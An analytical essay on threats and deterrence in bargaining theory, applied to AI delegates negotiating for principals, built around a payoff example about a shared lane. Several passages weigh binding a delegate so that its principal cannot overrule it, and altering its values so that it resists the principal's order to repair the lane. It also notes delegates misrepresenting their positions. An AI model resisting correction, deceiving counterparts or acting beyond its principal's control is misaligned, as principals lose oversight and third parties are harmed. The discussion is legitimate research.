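# Threats and deterrence: should AI bargaining delegates make threats, carry them out or refuse to give in to them?

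## What a threat is, and the three choices a bargaining delegate faces

In bargaining theory, a threat is a declared intention to do something that would hurt both sides unless the other side complies. Union members lose wages when they strike, a firm that starts a price war gives up some of its profit, and a nuclear power that retaliates may lose everything. Economists and philosophers have argued since the Cold War about when it makes sense to issue such threats and whether a rational person would ever carry one out after it had failed.

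Companies have begun to hand negotiations to AI agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, reports that agents running on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) are moving from pilot projects to production in procurement. According to the study, what matters to a firm is whether it would have authorised the deal its agent closes. The firm here is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom someone else bargains, and its agent is the *delegate*, which negotiates and decides on the principal's behalf. A principal can also ask whether it would have authorised the delegate to make a particular threat or give in to one.

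### Threats, assurances and warnings

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier set two conditions for a threat. The target must prefer giving in to ignoring the threat and suffering what follows. If the target does ignore it, the threatener must be better off dropping the matter than retaliating. Gauthier allowed that a retaliatory act might also count as a threat because it was immoral or illegal, but he set morality and law aside and considered only the threatener's loss from retaliating.

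In his example, Ann and Bob (names added) have farms on a lane that leads to the public road, with Bob's a little beyond Ann's. Bob maintains the stretch beyond Ann's farm, which only he uses, and they share the upkeep of the rest. Then Bob notices that Ann needs her part of the lane whether or not he helps, so she will presumably maintain it alone if she has to. He proposes to stop contributing. Ann answers that if he does, she will let the lane decay.

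Gauthier ranked the three possible outcomes for each farmer and left it there. Putting illustrative numbers on his ranking makes it possible to calculate:

| What happens | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps contributing | 10 | 8 |
| Bob stops and Ann maintains the lane alone | 6 | 10 |
| Bob stops and Ann lets the lane decay | 2 | 3 |

The outcomes are (10, 8), (6, 10) and (2, 3), with Ann's payoff first. Without a threat, Bob stops because he prefers 10 to 8, and Ann then pays for the lane herself because she prefers 6 to 2. Her threat meets both of Gauthier's conditions, because Bob would rather have 8 than 3 and Ann, once Bob has stopped, would rather have 6 than 2.

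An *assurance* is a declared intention to do something that benefits the other side if it first does its part. Gauthier illustrated it with two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a fortnight later, and both do better if they bring in the two harvests together. The neighbour will help first only if he believes that the first farmer will return the favour. But when the neighbour's crops ripen, the first farmer will already have his own in, and he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Returning the help would only make him worse off, just as wrecking the lane would only make Ann worse off.

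Both cases have that awkward last step, but an assurance succeeds when the neighbour helps and the first farmer then has to do the costly thing he declared he would do, whereas Ann's threat succeeds when she never has to carry it out. The farmer who keeps his word still ends up better off than if he had harvested alone. If Ann lets the lane go, she ends up worse off than if she had made no threat. Gauthier did not count "If you don't help me, I won't help you" as a threat, even though it is conditional and the neighbour would dislike the result.

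In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used *warning* for a statement that sounds like a threat but only points out what the speaker would have every reason to do anyway. In his sense, telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an ethical study of threats between states, uses Martin Gunderson's example of a dancer who tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time. He is warning her if he says it will be an accident and threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose.

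The lane example shows how little may separate a threat from a warning. Suppose maintaining the lane alone were worth only 1 to Ann, because the work was ruinous, while letting it decay were still worth 2. The same sentence to Bob would then be a warning. The only difference is a payoff that Bob may be unable to see, which is one reason a delegate can find threats hard to recognise.

Some philosophers think the cost condition is too strict. Robert Nozick pointed out that a threatener may secretly hope the target will refuse, because refusal supplies an excuse. For example, a government that has always wanted a strip of land can announce that it will annex the strip unless its neighbour withdraws some troops, and that sounds like a threat. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* answers the objection by reading Schelling's condition as one about what the threatener conveys. The target has to believe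 that complying will make a difference, so the threatener must at least appear reluctant to carry out the threat. This reading seems right. It doesn't change the verdict on the lane example, since Ann really is reluctant, and it explains why threats tend to fail when the threatener seems eager to carry them out, because a target who expects the harm anyway gains nothing by giving in.

### Deterring and compelling

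Ann wants Bob to go on doing what he already does. Using a threat in this way, to stop someone from doing something, is called *deterrence*. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for making someone do something, which he thought was harder. A driver who parks across a road deters passively, because he can stay there indefinitely and leave other drivers to decide whether to hit him. A driver who wants to make a parked car move has to drive at it so fast that he cannot stop in time and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

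A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying indefinitely, whereas a deterrent threat needs none because the target picks the moment by crossing the line. The threatener also has to specify how much compliance is enough, while for deterrence "stop where you are" would do. And the threatener often has to start the harm and keep it up until the other side acts, since starting may be the only way to become bound to it. If Bob had quit last year, Ann would need to tell him by what date he must return and how many loads of gravel he owes, and she might have to let the potholes grow and live at (2, 3) while she waited. So the threatener has to be able to bear a compellent threat for as long as the pressure takes to work, whereas a deterrent threat can be out of all proportion to what it protects, provided it is never carried out.

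### Why should Bob believe her?

A threat is *credible* when its target has good reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out. Bob gets 8 if he keeps contributing. If he stops, he gets 3 if Ann carries out her threat and 10 if she backs down. If *q* is the chance that she carries it out, his expected payoff from stopping is 3*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 7*q*, which is less than 8 when *q* is greater than 2/7. To keep Bob contributing, Ann only needs to convince him that the chance is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

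Without a threat, Ann gets 6. If she threatens and means it, she gets 10 when Bob gives in and 2 when he does not. If *p* is the chance that he gives in, a sincere threat gives her 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 6 when *p* is more than one half.

If the threat fails and Bob stops contributing, Ann can have 6 by maintaining the lane or 2 by letting it go, so carrying out the threat loses her 4. She can't justify that loss as part of a plan that benefited her, because she would have had 6 if she had never threatened. Gauthier's 1994 verdict on the lane threat rests on this comparison. Bob can work this out in advance. If he expects Ann to choose the better outcome whenever a choice arises, he puts *q* at zero, far below 2/7, and stops contributing.

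With these numbers, Ann loses nothing if a bluff fails, since she falls back to 6, so Bob should suspect one. Gauthier assumed, for the cases that interested him, that the listener is good at judging sincerity and the speaker is bad at deceiving, so only a sincere declaration has any effect. And Ann cannot sincerely intend to wreck the lane if she already knows that she will have no reason to do so.

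The best-known form of the puzzle comes from nuclear strategy. Retaliating after an attack "would just inflict further, useless harm", as David Lewis (1984) put it in *Devil's Bargains*, but the intention to retaliate might prevent the attack. It may then seem right to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it. Lewis listed two ways other philosophers had avoided this conclusion. Some concluded that forming the intention is wrong after all, and others, like Gauthier, that fulfilling it is right.

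Schelling was more interested in how people get around the problem in practice. His answer was commitment, which he took to include three methods. A threatener can remove the option of backing down, like a driver who is going too fast to stop. She can pass the final decision to somebody with a motive to follow through, as people do when they turn a claim over to an insurance company. Or she can make backing down so unpleasant that she would rather go ahead, for instance by arranging to look like a coward in public if she does not. In the lane example, backing down is worth 6 to Ann and carrying out the threat is worth 2, so the third method requires a penalty of more than 4 for backing down. With a smaller penalty she would still prefer to maintain the lane, and if Bob knows the figure he will ignore her. A bargainer may therefore be unable to threaten only because she cannot impose a large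 enough penalty on herself, which Schelling recognised as a paradox.

He also refuted the idea that a threat works only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. If Bob's payoff from a decayed lane rose to 7, Ann would lose 4 by carrying out the threat and Bob would lose only 3, compared with a lane that Ann maintains alone. Bob would still give in if he were sure she would do it, because giving in gets him 8 rather than 7. But he would have to be surer than before, since giving in is now better for him only if the chance that she carries out the threat exceeds two thirds.

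### What a delegate changes

So far we have treated Ann as a person who can change her mind. If she sends a delegate, she can decide beforehand what it will do when a threat fails, and nobody needs to reconsider when Bob stops paying. Schelling had already described passing the decision to another party, but a human agent needs a motive to follow through and may come to regret the job. With an AI delegate, the builder can build in the chosen response. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) changed how language models respond to certain threats in three ways: instructions in the prompt, further training on examples, and surrounding code that puts the decision to the model in separate steps.

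Bob cannot read Ann's mind, but Ann could let him read her delegate's instructions, or test a copy of it on a hundred imaginary lanes and count how often it carries out a failed threat. Inspection would then take the place of Gauthier's good judge of sincerity. Ann could even choose the probability *q* that her delegate carries out a failed threat, which is hard for a person to do convincingly. Threatening then benefits her whenever *p* exceeds *q*/(1 + *q*). For a delegate that always follows through, this threshold is the one half found above. For one that follows through two times in seven, the point at which Bob becomes indifferent, it is only 2/9. The question is then what sort of delegate Ann had reason to send, rather than what she would have reason to do once Bob has stopped. If she uses the same delegate in a thousand negotiations, that choice applies to all of them.

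It is hard to be sure that a language model's commitments are fixed before bargaining starts, and this is a serious problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outside agents, warns that an agent's negotiating strategy can emerge at runtime. Even if a principal has committed to fair dealing, whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it during the negotiation. The framework also lists cheap talk, in which an agent misrepresents its position to get a deal, among the likely failures. A delegate's own announcement that it is bound to retaliate is therefore weak evidence. Its instructions are better evidence and its behaviour under test is better still, though Bob would have to infer how it will treat him from how it treated others. Builders can aim to fix a delegate's commitments in advance, but they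 will succeed to varying degrees.

### Three choices and five answers

A principal has to decide, deliberately or by default, whether its delegate makes threats, whether it carries them out when they fail, and whether it gives in to threats from others. These choices are separate. A delegate can make threats and never carry them out, but a competent inspection would expose the bluff and make its threats useless. A delegate that never makes threats still needs a way to respond to them, and a delegate in general use will sometimes be in a position to threaten and sometimes be threatened.

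Each side's best choice depends on the other's delegate. What Ann's delegate does when a threat fails sets Bob's *q*, and how readily Bob's delegate yields sets Ann's *p*. A sincere threat is a bad choice for Ann if Bob's delegate never yields (*p* = 0), and refusing is a bad choice for Bob if Ann's always follows through (*q* = 1). If both principals have built firm delegates and neither finds out about the other's in time, the lane decays and they get (2, 3), the worst outcome for both.

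Five answers have serious defenders or arguments. The first is Gauthier's 1984 defence of deterrence, as reconstructed in MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), which holds that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. The second is Gauthier's 1994 revision, which permits a threatener to carry out a failed threat only if a whole policy of threatening, failures included, leaves her better off than having no such policy. A third answer gives coercion no weight and divides the gains according to what each side contributes, in contrast to Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended the theory of bargaining to situations in which threats play a role. A fourth is to build delegates that refuse to give in, in the hope that nobody will bother to threaten them. Fifth, Oesterheld and colleagues would let threats go on working as they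 do now but give the delegate an additional goal, such as preventing the other side from burning its own money. A threatener could then target that goal, and a failed threat would do the principal no harm.

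## Make threats and carry them out: Gauthier's 1984 defence of deterrence

Once Bob has stopped contributing, Ann has no reason to do what she threatened. Nuclear strategists faced the same problem in the 1950s. According to Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, they came to accept that fighting an all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, and therefore irrational, but still held that threatening one could be rational. But a leader who knows retaliating would be irrational seems unable to mean the threat, and an enemy who knows she is rational will not believe it. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier tried to show that she can mean it, because carrying out the threat is rational too.

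Davion (1995) sets out Gauthier's example in *Souci et connexion dans l'éthique de la politique générale*. A nation wants as few nuclear strikes as possible, and ideally none. It most wants its threat to succeed, and least wants to launch its own missiles, which would only add to the total. Its leaders think a sincere threat is their best protection, since the enemy might discover a bluff. If the enemy attacks anyway, the nation's own preferences favour holding its fire. Gauthier claimed that retaliating could still be rational, even if it brought no benefit such as a lesson to others or a stronger position later.

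### When the intention pays

Gauthier weighed the benefits of successful deterrence against the harms of failure, each according to its probability. The symbols below are a reconstruction of his test. No attack is worth 1, an attack followed by retaliation is worth 0, and an unanswered attack is worth *u*, which is between 0 and 1. The chance of an attack is *x* if the nation does not intend to retaliate and *y* if it does.

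Without the intention, the nation can expect (1 − *x*) + *xu*. With it, the nation can expect 1 − *y*, because any attack now leads to the outcome worth 0. Forming the intention therefore maximises expected utility when

(*x* − *y*) / *x* > *u*.

The left side is the proportion by which the threat cuts the risk of attack. This proportion has to be larger when retaliation would add more damage. Suppose the risk without a threat is 10 per cent. If an unanswered attack would be almost as bad as mutual destruction, *u* might be 0.2, and the threat has to bring the risk below 8 per cent. If the country could largely recover from an unanswered attack but not from a full exchange, *u* might be 0.9, and the threat has to bring the risk below 1 per cent.

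On the lane, Ann's best outcome is 10, her worst is 2, and maintaining the lane alone gives her 6, so *u* is one half. Bob is certain to stop contributing if she makes no threat (*x* = 1), so the threat has to bring that chance below one half, the same threshold as before. If Bob would have kept contributing four times in ten anyway, *x* is 0.6, and the threat is worth making only if it brings the chance of his stopping below 0.3. A delegate that threatens everyone by default will threaten many people who had no plan to take advantage of its principal. Those threats prevent very little and add a risk of retaliation that harms the principal.

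### From intending to doing

Most of the dispute is about Gauthier's next step. In MacIntosh's reconstruction, it starts from the thought that if intending to retaliate were irrational, nobody would believe a free and rational agent's threats, so she could never benefit from deterrence. But a rational action is one that maximises expected utility, and forming the intention does that, so forming it is rational. Gauthier added that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so if it is rational to intend to retaliate, retaliating must be rational too.

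He reached the same conclusion from the way deterrence works. The intention to retaliate deters only if it would probably lead to retaliation. If the agent stays rational, free and well informed, the intention would lead to retaliation only if retaliating were rational.

MacIntosh remarked that these sound like bad arguments, since they seem to infer that something is true because it would be useful if it were. He suggested in their defence that what is rational, unlike what is true, may depend on what benefits the agent. Gauthier's account of *dispositions*, or settled ways of choosing, develops this idea. One kind of agent picks the best available act every time she has a choice. Another first adopts whichever disposition is best for her to have and then acts on it. Enemies have no reason to fear retaliation from the first kind of agent, so she would do better, by her own standard, to become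 the second kind.

Gauthier argued that if it is rational for an agent to adopt a disposition to retaliate, it is also rational for her to act on it, provided that nothing has changed except that deterrence has failed, which she foresaw might happen. She already took the harm of retaliating into account, weighted by its probability, when she adopted the disposition, so he thought that considering it again after the attack would count it twice. In his view, a fully rational agent assesses large stretches of her conduct together instead of reconsidering at every step.

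Suppose Ann thought her threat had an 80 per cent chance of success. She was choosing between a certain 6 and a gamble worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If Bob stops, she has lost the gamble. Maintaining the lane after all would turn it into a gamble she couldn't lose, but if Bob had expected her to do that, the threat would not have had an 80 per cent chance of success.

### The case for a delegate that never reconsiders

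A human leader who wants to be the kind of agent Gauthier describes has to acquire the disposition to carry out threats that were rational to make, and she may find when deterrence fails that she hasn't acquired it. A principal can instead try to build an AI delegate that has this disposition.

A puzzle invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka and retold by MacIntosh shows why this helps. Someone offers you a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You get the money even if you never drink it. Since you will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, it seems you can't honestly intend to tonight. But if the offer were a million dollars for drinking the toxin now, you would drink it. MacIntosh compared this second offer to pressing a button that commits a machine to retaliate if an attack comes. Pressing the button, like sending a delegate,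 is a single act with a good expected result, and a rational person can do it even if she could never bring herself to retaliate after an attack.

Such a delegate can show its instructions to anyone because it will certainly carry out its threats, whereas a bluffer has to hide its instructions. The more closely Bob inspects the delegate, the better its threats work and the less often it has to carry them out. If the threats work 95 times in 100, Ann can expect 9.6, and the lane decays in one dispute out of 20. If they always work, she gets 10 and the lane never decays. A principal who rejects the design in that case accepts 6 instead of 10 to avoid an act that would never take place, which is hard to justify by the results.

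The argument weakens when threats only usually work. Bob may misread the message, or his own delegate may never yield, and if Ann's delegate never reconsiders, it will wreck the lane anyway. Gauthier's proviso raises another problem. Suppose Bob stops because he has broken his leg. If Ann's plan didn't account for injuries, it doesn't justify letting the lane go, so a delegate that follows Gauthier would have to check why Bob stopped. But Bob can invent any excuse that the delegate accepts. Ann has to choose between a delegate that sometimes punishes people who are injured and one that a good liar can exploit.

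### Right to build, wrong to carry out

Kavka took a different view of threats like these in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). The article became the first chapter of his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), which defines the situation he had in mind. A defender reasonably believes that she can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by intending to harm innocent people if it occurs, and that the intention will very likely work. The stakes are so high that having the intention is much better for everyone's welfare, taken together, than not having it. But if the offence happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

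Kavka concluded that it can be right for her to form the intention and wrong to act on it. This contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He argued that intentions usually matter only because of the acts they lead to, so people judge the two alike. But a deterrent intention also affects what others do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

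Other philosophers kept the principle and drew opposite conclusions from it. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Dworkin cites Anthony Kenny as arguing that nuclear deterrence is wrong because using nuclear weapons is wrong. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Kenny held that retaliating after an attack would be morally no better than attacking first, and would not be rational either. Others reason that if the intention to retaliate is permissible, so is retaliating. Kavka calls them "Retaliators" in his book, and he firmly rejected both positions.

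Kavka was writing about morality, and Gauthier about how to serve one's ends, whatever they are. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis pointed out that this difference disappears if the ends are good and urgent enough. He agreed with most of Gauthier's paper and rejected only the inference that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. He thought the two should be judged separately because they are different actions at different times. If deterrence requires the intention to retaliate, and retaliating would do no good, then in his view it is right to form the intention and wrong to retaliate.

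Lewis also reported Gauthier's reply, quoting a conference draft, parts of which were left out of the published paper. Gauthier said that this objection amounted to his own view. He then called it inconsistent, because someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot reject the actions that the policy requires. By calling an action irrational, he explained, he meant that it should not be performed. Lewis answered that he meant the same. He held that the leader should form the intention to retaliate but should not retaliate, and added that, sadly, forming the intention might cause her to retaliate.

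Lewis seems to have the stronger argument. Ann compares 8.4 with 6 when she chooses a policy, and 2 with 6 when she chooses an act after Bob has stopped. She can accept both results without contradicting herself, since they answer different questions. Gauthier was right that she can't adopt the policy while planning not to follow it, but this only shows what it takes to deter Bob. It gives her no reason to prefer 2 to 6 once he has stopped.

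So a principal may have good reason to build a retaliating delegate whose retaliation would still be wrong. Anyone able to stop the delegate at that moment, such as an engineer with access to the system, would have a reason to do so. The principal could not defend the decayed lane by citing how often the threat had worked before. She would have to defend sending the delegate, and she could not call the result an accident. Kavka distinguished between driving an ill person to hospital at an unsafe speed, which risks killing somebody by accident, and joining a violent gang, which risks turning you into someone who kills on purpose. Building a delegate to retaliate is closer to joining the gang, because the delegate retaliates by design.

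Kavka's permission covers only threats that prevent catastrophes involving grave injustice, so a firm whose delegate threatens a supplier to win a discount can't rely on it. Kavka also thought that someone who already had a useful but wicked intention might do wrong by reforming herself. By the same reasoning, in the extreme cases that the permission covers, the owner of a retaliating delegate might do wrong by updating it so that it no longer retaliates.

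Lewis doubted that real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical at all. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of his country was left or whether striking back might still save some of it, so he could never be sure that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance. Intending to retaliate only if it would do some good would be frightening enough to deter an attack. Many commercial threats avoid the paradox because carrying them out can protect a firm's reputation. A firm that lets one supplier get away with something may be treated worse by the next. But when Ann's delegate deals once with a stranger, in private, and both know the payoffs, she has neither the commander's uncertainty nor a reputation to protect, so the paradox may be more real in her case than it was between the superpowers.

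### Planning again after the threat has failed

Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh reports and develops, accepted Gauthier's rule that one should act on the disposition it is beneficial to have, and used it against him. Before an attack, an agent benefits from being disposed to retaliate. After the attack, but before she launches her missiles, she benefits from being disposed not to. The rule therefore supports retaliation if she applies it early and restraint if she applies it late. MacIntosh could find no principled reason to prefer the earlier answer, especially as the later one is closer to the act and reflects what the agent knows by then.

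It is true, as one might reply, that an agent who plans again after an attack will never deter anyone. But this shows only that sticking to the earlier plan would be useful, and MacIntosh called it wishful thinking to be moved by that usefulness.

Davion turned the objection into a rule, the *reconsideration principle*, which holds that consequences justify a policy at a given time only if following it is likely to do some good then or later. She accepted that a good policy can require individual acts that do harm. For example, a policy of never punishing innocent people can rule out a punishment that would have calmed a frightened public, but the policy is still justified because it brings benefits such as trust in the courts. In Gauthier's example, retaliating after deterrence has failed brings no further benefits. The leaders set out to prevent devastation and end up adding to it because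 their plan once depended on their willingness to retaliate.

If Ann builds a delegate that obeys Davion's principle, it will maintain the lane when Bob stops, and if Bob inspects the delegate, he will stop. The principle gives the better result after every failed threat but makes threats of this kind useless beforehand. It is hard to reject for someone who cares about the outcome of a single dispute, but a principal choosing a delegate for many disputes has to count what she would lose by it in the others.

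Vorobej's objection doesn't apply to a delegate that can't plan again, but Gauthier can't say that such a delegate rationally chose to retaliate. MacIntosh compared a fixed disposition to a doomsday machine inside someone's head. He also imagined a poisoner who repents after the victim has drunk the soup, when there is no antidote. The poisoner killed freely and rationally, but made that choice before the victim drank the soup. On this view, if Ann's fixed delegate lets the lane decay, Ann did that when she sent the delegate.

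Delegates that run on language models are likely to fall somewhere in between. If the model reasons about its next move and its instructions tell it to serve Ann, it may well notice that 6 is more than 2. Its builder can suppress that reasoning when the model decides whether to carry out the threat, or allow it and accept a weaker threat. Gauthier himself later revised his argument, acknowledging in 1994 that the new version "sometimes departs significantly" from the earlier papers. MacIntosh found problems with both versions in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013).

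### What it takes to be bound

The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour objected to the calculation itself, arguing that Gauthier's calculus of deterrence is sensible only if precommitments make it certain that the retaliator will carry out its threats. They were writing about superpowers, but their condition is also hard for AI delegates to meet, because the principal usually remains in charge.

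Suppose Ann can still overrule her delegate. When Bob stops, she prefers 6 to 2, so she will overrule it. Bob knows this, so he can ignore any instructions the delegate has to retaliate. A firm that requires a manager to approve every destructive action undermines its own threats in the same way, though the requirement is a sensible precaution for other reasons.

Ann does not have to give up all control, however. Bob contributes as long as he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 2/7, so the threat works even if something calls it off up to 5/7 of the time (about 71 per cent). Ann could leave that decision to a random draw that she can't influence, or to a third party with a known record of sometimes refusing to intervene. Either would cut the damage from failed threats by more than half without making them useless, provided that Bob believes the odds. She can't leave the decision to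 her own judgement at the time, because she would always call off the threat.

Kavka thought the situations he described would be rare, because a bluff would usually be enough. A bluff is less likely to work when Bob can read the delegate's instructions. That gives a principal who wants to deter him a reason to actually bind the delegate to carry out its threats, and so to give up her own ability to correct it.

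### Changing what the delegate wants

MacIntosh thought that Gauthier had reached the right conclusion with the wrong argument. Both Gauthier and his critics had taken the agent's preferences as fixed. But if her preference for as little harm as possible invites an attack, she would satisfy that preference better by changing it. She should come to prefer as little harm as possible unless the enemy attacks, and retaliation above everything else if it does. She can then sincerely intend to retaliate, and if she is attacked, retaliating will be what she prefers.

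Lewis had considered a similar idea, that implanting an intention means implanting a desire, because an intention requires some desire to carry it out. He replied that if the new desire fits badly with the agent's other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it does not serve her desires as a whole. MacIntosh answered that the agent must revise the whole set of desires, so that nothing in it outweighs retaliation after an attack. If she succeeds, her old preference for less harm no longer gives her a reason to change back.

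It is hard for a person to rearrange her values like this, but a builder can do it for a delegate by choosing which outcomes to reward. Suppose the builder of Ann's delegate changes only one payoff, so that the delegate values a decayed lane, after Bob has stopped contributing, at 7 instead of 2. When Bob stops, the delegate lets the lane decay, because 7 is more than the 6 it would get from maintaining it. It would still rather have Bob contribute, since that is worth 10. If the builder had set the value of a decayed lane at 12, the delegate would want Bob to stop and would have a reason to provoke him.

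Even at 7, there is a problem if the delegate also decides when to threaten. A threat with only a 10 per cent chance of success is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7, or 7.3, to the delegate, which beats the 6 from making no threat. To Ann, it is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8. The delegate would make threats that leave her much worse off, because it no longer values a failed threat as she does. MacIntosh's agent avoids this by choosing her new preferences on the basis of her old ones. A principal would similarly need the delegate to use Ann's real payoffs to decide whether to threaten, and the altered payoffs only to decide what to do after a threat fails.

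MacIntosh's proposal also works less well when a delegate acts for someone else. His agent no longer regrets retaliating, because her preferences have changed, but Ann's preferences stay the same when her delegate's change. The delegate may act rationally by its own values when it lets the lane decay, but Ann still ends up with 2 when she could have had 6. If she then tells it to repair the lane, it has a reason of its own to resist, because it now prefers the lane unrepaired.

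## Threaten only when the whole policy pays: Gauthier's 1994 revision

By 1994, Gauthier held that a rational agent should keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it. He no longer thought it was enough for the commitment to have been a good bet when she made it. If she can see in advance that a commitment will fail this test, she can't sincerely make it. He still held that she can bind herself to do something that will not benefit her when the time comes, as long as the commitment passes the test.

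### Why promises usually pass

The farmer who is about to retire to Florida has received his neighbour's help and must decide whether to return it. In Gauthier's numbers for one version of this story, harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, harvesting together is worth 8, and taking the help without returning it is worth 10. If the farmer always picks the best act available, he will choose 10 over 8. His neighbour can predict this and doesn't help, so the farmer gets 5. Under Gauthier's test, the farmer compares 8 with 5 and returns the help.

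He can't plan to get the 10, because giving his word sincerely includes intending to keep it, though he might still break it later. Gauthier therefore limited an agent's later choices to acts that are *intentionally compatible* with what she has already done, meaning that she could have done the earlier thing while intending the later one. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket, because people can buy tickets they don't mean to use, but breaking a promise is not compatible with having made it sincerely.

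Gauthier reached the same conclusion about Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a donor pays you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. Being ill for a day with the million is better than being well without it, so Gauthier held that you should drink, even though you already have the money by then. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational. Gauthier asked his opponents to imagine a machine that would strap you to a couch before midnight and pour the toxin into your mouth at eight. If that convinced the donor, most people would put up with the night on the couch for a million dollars, and deciding to drink gets the same money without that night.

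His opponents can accept all this and still say that drinking is irrational once morning comes. Gauthier replied that on their view rational people have to outwit their own rationality to get the money, and he thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". This reply persuades only those who think that a theory of rationality should make life go well for whoever follows it. Whether a theory of rationality for people should do that is debatable, but a principal wants something close to it from the rules she gives a delegate.

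### Why a single failed threat does not

Ann's failed threat doesn't pass, since carrying it out leaves her with 2 instead of 6. She could come out ahead only if she had misjudged the costs, for instance if maintaining the lane alone turned out to be ruinous, which she can't have expected when she made the threat.

In 1984, Gauthier would have said that Ann should ask only whether the threat was a good bet given what she knew when she made it. In 1994 he rejected this answer because, when the threat fails, she learns that threatening was not her best course, though she had believed it was. The farmer learns nothing like this when his neighbour turns up to help.

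This argument is weaker than it looks. If Ann gave her threat an 80 per cent chance of working, she already knew it had a one in five chance of failing, so its failure doesn't show that the bet was bad. Gauthier granted that her estimate may have been reasonable. But in 1994 he judged the bet by how it turned out, whereas earlier he had judged it by how it looked when she made it.

The choice rules out some promises too. Suppose helping each other is worth 8 to the farmer with a probability of 0.8, and nothing otherwise. The average is 6.4, which is more than 5, so he would like to promise his help. But if helping each other turns out to be worth nothing, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, and under the test he need not keep it. He can therefore sincerely offer only to return the help if things turn out well. His neighbour gets 10 if the help is returned, nothing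 if it isn't, and 9 by working alone. The conditional offer is worth 8 to the neighbour on average, so the neighbour refuses it, and they both miss a deal they wanted.

### How a policy can pass

Gauthier concluded that threats can sometimes be rational, although summaries of the paper can leave the impression that he rejected them all. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a particular case, retaliation may cost the firm more than it brings in, even after counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy as a whole benefits the firm, it is still better off retaliating than it would have been with no policy, so retaliation passes the test.

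A threat policy commits the firm to issuing threats as well as carrying them out, so the firm now compares its position with never having had the policy, rather than with never having made this one threat.

In the lane example, each successful threat leaves Ann 4 better off than maintaining the road alone, and each failed threat leaves her 4 worse off. If she has ten such disputes and wins eight, the policy leaves her 32 − 8 = 24 ahead, even though she wrecks the lane in the other two.

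An *apocalyptic threat* is different. Suppose carrying out a threat would cost Ann 1,000 and making it gains her 4 each time it works. After 200 successes she has gained 800, so carrying it out after a single failure would leave her 200 worse off than if she had never threatened anyone. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand, making the threat gains her about 3 on average, so Gauthier's earlier theory would have recommended it. Under the later theory, she can't sincerely make the threat, because she can foresee that after a failure she would have no reason to carry it out.

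Gauthier counted the gains that an agent may still expect as well as those she already has, so a loss of 1,000 is not always apocalyptic. For example, 251 successes worth 4 each would outweigh it. But he had in mind threats that bring "utter disaster" on the threatener. A bankrupt firm doesn't collect next year's gains, so only the gains that would survive the failure matter.

Gauthier also suspected that threat policies benefit the threatener mainly against people who are less than fully rational, because the rational response may be a policy of *threat resistance*. If a fraction *r* of the people Ann threatens refuse to give in, she gains 4(1 − *r*) − 4*r*, or 4 − 8*r*, on average. She gains nothing if half of them refuse, and loses 4 per threat if they all do. Gauthier said only that threats *might* be irrational in a world of fully rational people, and he didn't pursue the idea. Assurances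 don't have this problem, because people don't protect themselves by resisting an offer of help they want.

### A rule for a delegate that bargains many times

The theory suggests a rule like this for a delegate. Before sending the delegate, the principal estimates how much better she will do over all its negotiations than with one that never threatens, counting the threats that fail. The delegate may make a threat only if those gains would make up for the loss from carrying it out. If the threat fails and the gains still make up for the loss, the delegate carries it out.

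Suppose Ann's delegate will handle 50 lane disputes in a year and wins four out of five. Each is worth 8.4 on average instead of 6, so the policy should earn about 120. The rule then forbids a threat that would lose her 1,000 if carried out, however unlikely it is to fail. Under the 1984 theory, a small enough probability of failure can justify any loss, so the delegate has to estimate that probability accurately. If the threat fails one time in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, its average value falls from about +3 to about −6. In practice, limiting the size of the loss protects Ann even when her delegate is overconfident.

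Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, reports that Gauthier later accepted an objection to this rule from Joe Mintoff. The first threat may fail before the policy has earned anything, and then the only reason to carry it out is the hope of future gains that may never arrive. The threatener may also be tempted to leave this threat unfulfilled and begin the policy tomorrow. If nobody would notice, tomorrow's gains are just as large and the threatener avoids the loss from carrying out the threat. If people would notice, ordinary concern for reputation already justifies carrying it out, so Gauthier's rule isn't needed.

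A principal who sends out a hundred copies of her delegate on the same day can be more confident that the gains will come. If each threat independently has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the failures will almost certainly not outnumber the successes. But the chances may not be independent. If most of the other side's delegates come from one builder that has made them refuse, nearly all the threats will fail. Large numbers also don't remove the temptation to make exceptions, since each copy would still do better by sparing its own lane.

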